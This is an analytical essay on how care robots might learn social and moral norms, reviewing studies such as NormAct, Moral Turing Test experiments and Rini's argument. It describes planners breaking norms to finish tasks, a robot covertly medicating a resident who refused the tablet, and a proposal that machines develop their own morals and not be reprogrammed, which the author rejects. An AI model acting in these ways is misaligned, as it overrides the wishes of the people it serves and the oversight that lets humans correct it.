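People agree more about some ethical questions than others. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked members of the public and ethics experts about a robot that helps an older adult sort pills. The public was cautious about letting the robot deceive someone who was doing the task badly, and most of the ethical theories the experts applied also supported caution. By contrast, *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) found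 comparatively low agreement about how to apply the seemingly uncontroversial norm that a household robot should clean up hazards first.

### Teachers who teach unevenly

Teachers who agree on a norm may still demonstrate it differently. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports simulations in which every demonstration completed the task, but differences in path, timing or angle of contact lowered the robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points. Twenty beginners, some of whom had received training, then taught a robot to handle blocks. The success rate was on average 63 percentage points higher for robots taught by the trained beginners, who still had an advantage on new tasks two months later.

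Those tasks tested skill, not ethics, but the same problem arises with norms. Suppose one nurse knocks and waits, while another knocks as she opens the door. Both would say they knocked, but a robot that learns from the second may treat knocking as just a sound to make while entering.

Teachers also misjudge what the robot has learned. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and quick responses convinced people that it was learning, and they exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it. A nurse may stop correcting a robot too soon if it nods attentively.

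Most research of this kind takes place in a laboratory with a roboticist present. In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) had care providers teach a robot assistive tasks over several visits, with training and adaptive feedback in place of a live expert. Nursing home staff would need similar support to teach a robot norms, and probably some way to see what it has learned.

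### Learning bad norms

Some of NormGym's hidden norms sort people by group. One requires characters in orange shirts to leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right. Another assigns each colour its own seats. The benchmark scores these like any other norm, so a newcomer that learns to segregate the café by shirt colour gets full marks. That is reasonable in a test of learning, but it shows that a newcomer able to learn norms from sanctions can also learn unjust ones.

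Prejudice on a real ward would be less obvious. Suppose staff take longer to answer the bell when a resident speaks little English. Nobody has stated this as a rule and nobody objects to it, so a robot that treats silence as approval will find nothing wrong. If it learns from demonstrations, it may copy the delay. Removing language from its data may not help, because room numbers or visitors' names can reveal much the same information. Engineers could compare the robot's responses to pairs of cases that differ only in the resident's language, but they would have to suspect the problem first.

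Adding more teachers doesn't necessarily help. Averaging their feedback removes one nurse's private dislikes but preserves a prejudice that most of the staff share. The residents harmed by that prejudice may also be the least able to correct the robot.

### Whose norms?

Malle argues that a robot should learn the norms of its community, which is why the norm format begins with S. This approach is attractive because it makes the robot predictable to the people around it and lets it start work before anyone has settled moral theory. No approach is better for silly rules. If residents line up for snacks along the window, the robot should line up there too.

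A nursing home contains several communities. The staff may expect each other to finish the medicine round by nine, while the residents expect nobody to wake them. Relatives, the manager and the doctor have expectations too. An article in Motherboard imagines a sick woman at home with a robot lent by the hospital. The robot attends to her needs but ignores what she wants. If its community is the hospital, it may be following its community's norms perfectly.

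Designers have to decide how to combine different people's choices, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the reward a robot learns depends on how they do it. In practice, the people who teach the robot most will have the most influence, and on a ward they are likely to be the staff on duty, not the residents. A home could at least ask residents to review what the robot has learned. The roboticist Vanderelst, introducing a survey about care robots and privacy, suggests that if people's opinions vary widely, users may have to tune a robot substantially before it starts work. Tuning by the user suits choices that affect only her, such as whether the robot may tell her daughter about a missed painkiller.

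A deeper objection is that a community's demands show what its norms are but not whether they are good. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their own result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. The usual remedy is to limit what local teachers can change, through law, professional codes and the written rules that hybrid designs already include. Those also come from communities, and although these are larger, large communities have been badly wrong. Still, the people a rule harms have more chance of being heard before it reaches the robot than they would if a single ward set the rule.

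If the staff seat residents for lunch in order of surname, the robot should learn to do the same. If they seat residents by skin colour, the robot should refuse and report the practice, however consistently the staff correct it for refusing. The corrections would look the same in both cases, so the robot could not learn from them which rule to reject.

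## How near robots come to human conduct and judgement

A robot needs both moral judgement and reliable conduct. It needs judgement to see that it may seat residents by surname but not by skin colour. Without reliable conduct, it could reject seating by skin colour and still push into the queue for snacks. Researchers usually test the two separately, and so far the language models that robots use as planners have done much better on judgement than on conduct.

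### A Turing test for morals

A fair test of judgement would give a machine and a group of people the same unfamiliar cases with the same information. If the case were a patient refusing a tablet, the people should be nurses, who would otherwise make the decision. Assessors would then compare the verdicts and reasons without knowing whether the machine or a person had written them. Some cases should be hard, because almost anyone can explain an easy one, such as why robbery is wrong.

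The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test. In Turing's original test, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In Allen's version, the questions are about morality. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, note that a machine could fail this test because its answers were noticeably better than the person's. Allen and colleagues therefore also suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

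Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz think imitation is the wrong basis for a test of a machine's morality. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, by reasoning as badly as some people do, or while behaving worse than it is able to. They would rather designers verify robots by making their reasoning open to inspection, so that people can use it to predict what the robots will do. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that every version of the test measures how well a machine talks about morality, when morality is mainly about actions.

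Part of Arnold and Scheutz's objection doesn't apply to the comparative version, because the machine doesn't have to imitate anyone. Thomas and Hussain are right about conduct, but it is still reasonable to look for judgement in a machine's answers.

### Students, a columnist and a language model

Aharoni and colleagues tried both versions in a simplified form, without conversation. They asked 68 undergraduates why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers picked the best undergraduate answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer to the same question. Then 286 American adults compared the ten pairs. Only seven of them guessed that a machine might have written any of the answers.

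Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous than the human ones, and agreed with them more often. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The margins were mostly modest. On a scale where preferring GPT-4 in all ten pairs would give it a lead of 10 points, its median lead was 3 points for intelligence and 1 for virtue. GPT-4 still passed the comparative test. It failed the original one because, once participants knew that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, 80.1% of them identified the chatbot's answer more than half the time. The quality of GPT-4's answers may have helped participants identify them.

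The comparison favoured the humans by using the best of 68 answers, but these came from students on an introductory philosophy course, and GPT-4's answers were about a quarter longer. The cases were also easy. Both answers about the armed robbery condemned it, so participants were comparing explanations and prose more than verdicts. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to the study, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its style.

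In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT models with ordinary people and with an expert ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, people in the first study rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, some of it from GPT-4o and some from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

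Scientific American quotes the conclusion that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". It also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would treat such findings with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. His caution seems sensible, since readers who can't resolve a dilemma may not recognise the best resolution.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a pilot study that addressed two of these weaknesses. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that differences in style would not decide the result. They also recruited people with experience of making ethical decisions and asked them whose advice was more useful, which is closer to what a nurse would want to know than which author seemed more virtuous.

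### Do good answers show good judgement?

A machine can rank acts much as people do and still misjudge how good or bad they are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which 940 people and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's average ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower.

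A model's ratings can correlate perfectly with people's and still be wrong for every act. Suppose people rate three acts at −2, 0 and +2, and a model rates them at −3.5, +0.5 and +4.5. A robot using this model would choose the best of the three as well as people do. But if it had to decide whether a colleague's lapse was bad enough to report to the manager, it would report far too often, because the model rates bad acts as worse than people do.

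People's ratings of an answer also depend on who they think wrote it. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older models in the GPT-3.5 family. New participants guessed the source of each answer correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed with the models more than with the humans. But overall they agreed less with any answer they believed a machine had written, and they often accepted a machine's answer when they assumed a person had written it.

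Like people, the two models were also more willing to sacrifice one person to save several if nobody had to touch the victim. The later model made this distinction much more sharply than people did. The distinction may be morally important, in which case the models learned something valuable from human text. But if it is only squeamishness, they learned a human mistake, and human raters who share that mistake would not give the models lower scores for it.

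Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that language models can produce verdicts and reasons that most people accept, which covers much of human-level judgement. But someone had already written out each case and selected the facts that mattered. A nurse, by contrast, has to notice that a resident winces when swallowing, and then think to ask about it.

### Errands with an unstated norm

A fair test of conduct would put robots and ordinary people in the same situations, give them the same instructions and count how often each group followed the relevant norms without a reminder. It would count serious violations separately, because forcing someone to take a tablet once is worse than forgetting to knock on ten occasions.

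In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built the robots' half of such a test, with 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. A planner receives a first-person picture, a copy with the objects numbered, an instruction and a list of possible actions, such as moving to an object, speaking to someone, knocking or waiting. It can complete every task with or without breaking a social norm. For example, one instruction is to go to a bin across the road, and the picture shows a pedestrian crossing that the instruction doesn't mention.

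The planners, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, reached the goal in 67.4% of 1,650 trials but kept the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. They broke the norm in 779 of the trials where they reached the goal, or about seven in ten.

Reminders made the planners much more likely to keep the norm. When Zhao and colleagues named only a broad category of rule, as in "Please follow traffic rules", the planners kept the norm in 43.9% of trials. When they stated the specific rule, the figure rose to 63.8%. The planners both kept the norm and reached the goal in 50.6% of these trials. In one task, a friend asks the robot to help find a ball, which is in somebody's bedroom. Without a reminder, the planners kept out of the bedroom and left the ball alone in 0.7% of trials. When the instruction told them not to enter a bedroom without permission, they did so in 71.3%.

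Even a specific rule did not always produce good conduct. Another task required the planner to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation. The specific rule raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which the planner also asked its question fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In the roadside task, telling planners to use the crossing barely changed the results (37.3% to 38.7%), which suggests that some planners failed because they could not find the route, not because they did not know the rule.

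NormAct has no human scores, and people might not score 100% either. None of the planners washed the bowl when told only to eat some bread, or put the mop back when told only to clean the floor. A person playing the same simulation might also stop once the stated task was done, and might well walk through an open door to fetch a ball if its owner had asked them to look for it. The planners' failure to queue is harder to excuse. They waited their turn in 9.3% of trials, and few adults would walk past everyone else in a queue to collect a parcel.

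### Noticing what matters

Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help to find out what it lacked.

| What Gemini 3 Pro received with the task | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| A broad category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| A description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
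| Five norms retrieved from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A hint from a small model that had seen the scene | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

Describing the facts helped planners almost as much as stating the rule, while general norms from a database hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that noticing the relevant evidence is harder for planners than knowing norms. That fits the studies of moral advice, in which language models did well on cases that somebody had already described.

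The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. People wrote the descriptions, and some of the descriptions did more than describe. The bedroom description includes an instruction for the planner to consider whether it should enter even though the door is open, which comes close to stating the norm. By contrast, nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant to the scene.

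The small model, NormPredictor, is better evidence because it had to find the relevant facts by itself. Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1,100 artificial pictures with matching descriptions of the scene and its norm. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of the test scenes, and its hints more than doubled the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm. When the researchers gave NormPredictor the task without the picture, Gemini 3 Pro both completed the task and followed the norm in 15.8% of trials, fewer than with no hint. A nursing home might use a model like this to remind its robot that a resident has a visitor before the robot mentions her medicine.

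Developers have released newer models since these three, so current planners may well do better. They are unlikely to have closed the gap, since newer models still failed often in NormGym. Planners handle physical danger, which the ASIMOV benchmarks measure, better than manners like these.

A physical robot would probably do worse than its planner. NormAct leaves out faulty sensors, clumsy movements and relationships that develop over months, and its scenes are much shorter than a nurse's shift. If a planner chose well in 50.6% of scenes and the robot carried out its plan correctly nine times in ten, the robot would succeed in about 46%. On this evidence, robots are still some way from human-level conduct in ordinary social situations, though measuring the gap would require testing people in the same scenes.

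### Can a pupil surpass its teachers?

A robot that simply copies demonstrations can at best match its human teachers, but one that works out what makes one demonstration better than another could surpass them.

Suppose three nurses each visit ten bedrooms. One knocks at four doors, one at six and one at eight, and the residents rank the rounds, preferring more knocking. The robot assumes that the reward for a round is R = *wk*, where *k* is the number of doors at which the nurse knocked and *w* is a weight it has to learn. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that residents prefer the round with eight knocks to the one with six is

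P = exp(8w) / (exp(8w) + exp(6w)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2w))

This probability is more than one half only if *w* is positive (with *w* = 1 it is 88%), so the robot learns a positive weight from the rankings. It then plans the round with the highest reward and knocks at all ten doors, two more than it would have by copying the best nurse. Planning also let Wu and Lin's simulated robot comfort more crying babies than the people it had learned from.

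The same reasoning can go badly wrong. Suppose nurses demonstrate reminding a forgetful resident to take her tablet once, twice and three times, and her family ranks the demonstrations with more reminders higher. A robot that assumes the reward keeps rising will remind her thirty times. The number of doors limits the knocking to ten, but reminders have no such limit, and the rankings don't show where reminding becomes nagging. The robot needs either a low-ranked demonstration with too many reminders or somebody to correct it when it proposes a fourth.

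A robot can also outperform each of its teachers by learning from many of them. If nurses are each right about 80% of cases and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right more often than any single nurse. But half of each nurse's mistakes might come from a false belief they all share, perhaps that residents with dementia never mean it when they refuse. The vote would then always be wrong in the 10% of cases where they all make that mistake, even though each nurse is still right 80% of the time.

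| Nurses voting | Vote is right if all mistakes are independent | Vote is right if half of each nurse's mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 11 | 99% | 90% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 90% |

If the nurses teaching a robot all trained together and work on the same ward, adding more than about five of them helps almost nothing. A few outsiders with different blind spots, such as residents, relatives or staff from another home, would help more than another hundred colleagues. A planner that has learned from human writing has had millions of teachers, but that doesn't protect it from mistakes that most of the writers shared.

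Some systems can't combine different teachers' judgements. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, the Andersons' early program for cases where a patient refuses treatment. MedEthEx needs one definite answer for each training case, so it cannot learn from two ethicists who disagree, and at best it approximates the ethicist who trained it. It might still be more consistent than its trainer, because it doesn't get tired and always applies the same principle. But if the trainer always gives too little weight to a patient's wishes, the program will too.

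### Could robots be better than people?

In the Robohub article, Malle says he thinks robots have some advantages over people, no matter who teaches them. He argues that a well-built robot won't be selfish, so its goals need not compete with other people's, and that anger, envy and fear won't bias its decisions. Arkin makes a stronger claim about war. According to Sharkey, Arkin doubts that a robot could be perfectly ethical in battle but is convinced that it could behave more ethically than human soldiers.

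Arkin gives six reasons why robots could behave more ethically than soldiers in war. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire and risk destruction. It may have better sensors than a soldier, and designers can leave out emotions that would cloud its judgement. It wouldn't be prone to "scenario fulfillment", which means interpreting a situation to fit one's expectations. It could combine information from several sources faster than people can, and it could monitor how everyone on the battlefield behaves and report what it saw.

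Some of these advantages carry over to a nursing home. If a confused resident hits a robot, it has no temper to lose and no reason to hit back. It can wait twenty minutes for someone to finish dressing without resenting the delay, and it could report a nurse who handled people roughly. (Residents might not welcome a machine that watched everybody in order to do so.)

Tests of current planners count against two of the other claims. A robot may have no selfish desires, but its task can lead it to neglect norms in much the same way. In NormAct, planners often completed the errand at the expense of the norm. Even when they knew the specific rule, an automatic classifier attributed 21.9% of trials to a poor trade-off between the two. Designers would have to do more than leave out selfishness to achieve Malle's harmony between a robot's goals and people's norms. Planners can also show scenario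 fulfilment. In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol was slow to give up a mistaken belief about a norm.

Sharkey also relays Matthias's objections to Arkin. Many of the military rules that Arkin's governor would enforce are unclear or contradict one another. In Kosovo, soldiers could open fire on someone who was about to endanger life if there was no other way to prevent it, and applying that rule requires understanding people's intentions. The military could also override the governor when it judged the need great enough. Unlike a soldier, who can refuse an immoral order, the governor has no way to question its commands. This last objection applies to care robots too, because a home is safer if at least one nurse would refuse a manager's order to ignore a troublesome resident's bell.

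Malle hopes that people and robots will work as partners, each doing what they do best and checking the other's conduct. This seems more promising than a contest between them, because people and robots tend to fail in different ways. A robot could remind a tired nurse to wash her hands, and the nurse could stop the robot from walking into a bedroom.

### Is human morality the right standard?

All these comparisons assume that robots ought to be moral in the way people are. The philosopher Regina Rini, who doubts this, contrasts two views of morality in *Raising good robots*. On the "Celestial" view, held by Plato and Kant, moral truths apply to any rational being. On the "Organic" view, which goes back to Aristotle, morality grows out of the nature of the creature that has it.

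If the Celestial view is right, robots should be like people only if people have roughly worked out what is right, and should otherwise be better than people. Rini imagines a driverless car carrying two children to school when three others appear in the road. The car can save the three only by swerving into a ditch, where its two passengers will drown. A strictly impartial car would swerve, and the passengers' parents would be horrified. Rini argues that people could not tell whether such a car was morally better than they are or badly wrong. People can judge a Go program by whether it wins, but they have no agreed way to score morality, so they would probably switch the car off.

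Garcia and colleagues' results give this prediction some support, since people were less inclined to agree with a judgement if they believed a machine had made it. But people can sometimes recognise a moral improvement, as many Americans did when they changed their minds about gay relatives. A robot that gave good reasons might likewise persuade its teachers, at least if its moral judgement was only slightly better than theirs.

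On the Organic view, a human morality might not suit robots, because they aren't born, don't age and have no ancestors. Designers could train them to think like people anyway, but Rini imagines a robot that eventually asks why. The truthful answer would be that a human morality made it useful and safe for people. Rini compares such training to oppression and expects that the robot would suffer when it understood the reason. This argument depends on robots being able to suffer, which nobody has shown, and it doesn't apply to a machine that merely puts tablets away when residents refuse them.

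Rini proposes treating intelligent machines like adolescent children. They would start with human norms, because people wouldn't allow anything else, and then develop their own. People should argue with the machines but not reprogram them, provided they can give intelligible reasons, meaning ones that someone might find morally motivating even if others disagree. People should step in only to prevent obvious, immediate harm.

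It would be far too permissive to accept a care robot's conduct whenever its reason is intelligible and it does no obvious harm. Suppose the robot hides a resident's tablet in her yoghurt and explains that she would otherwise have a stroke. Many families would accept that reason, and the tablet may do her good. But she had refused it, and the home should be able to change the robot's software by the next morning.
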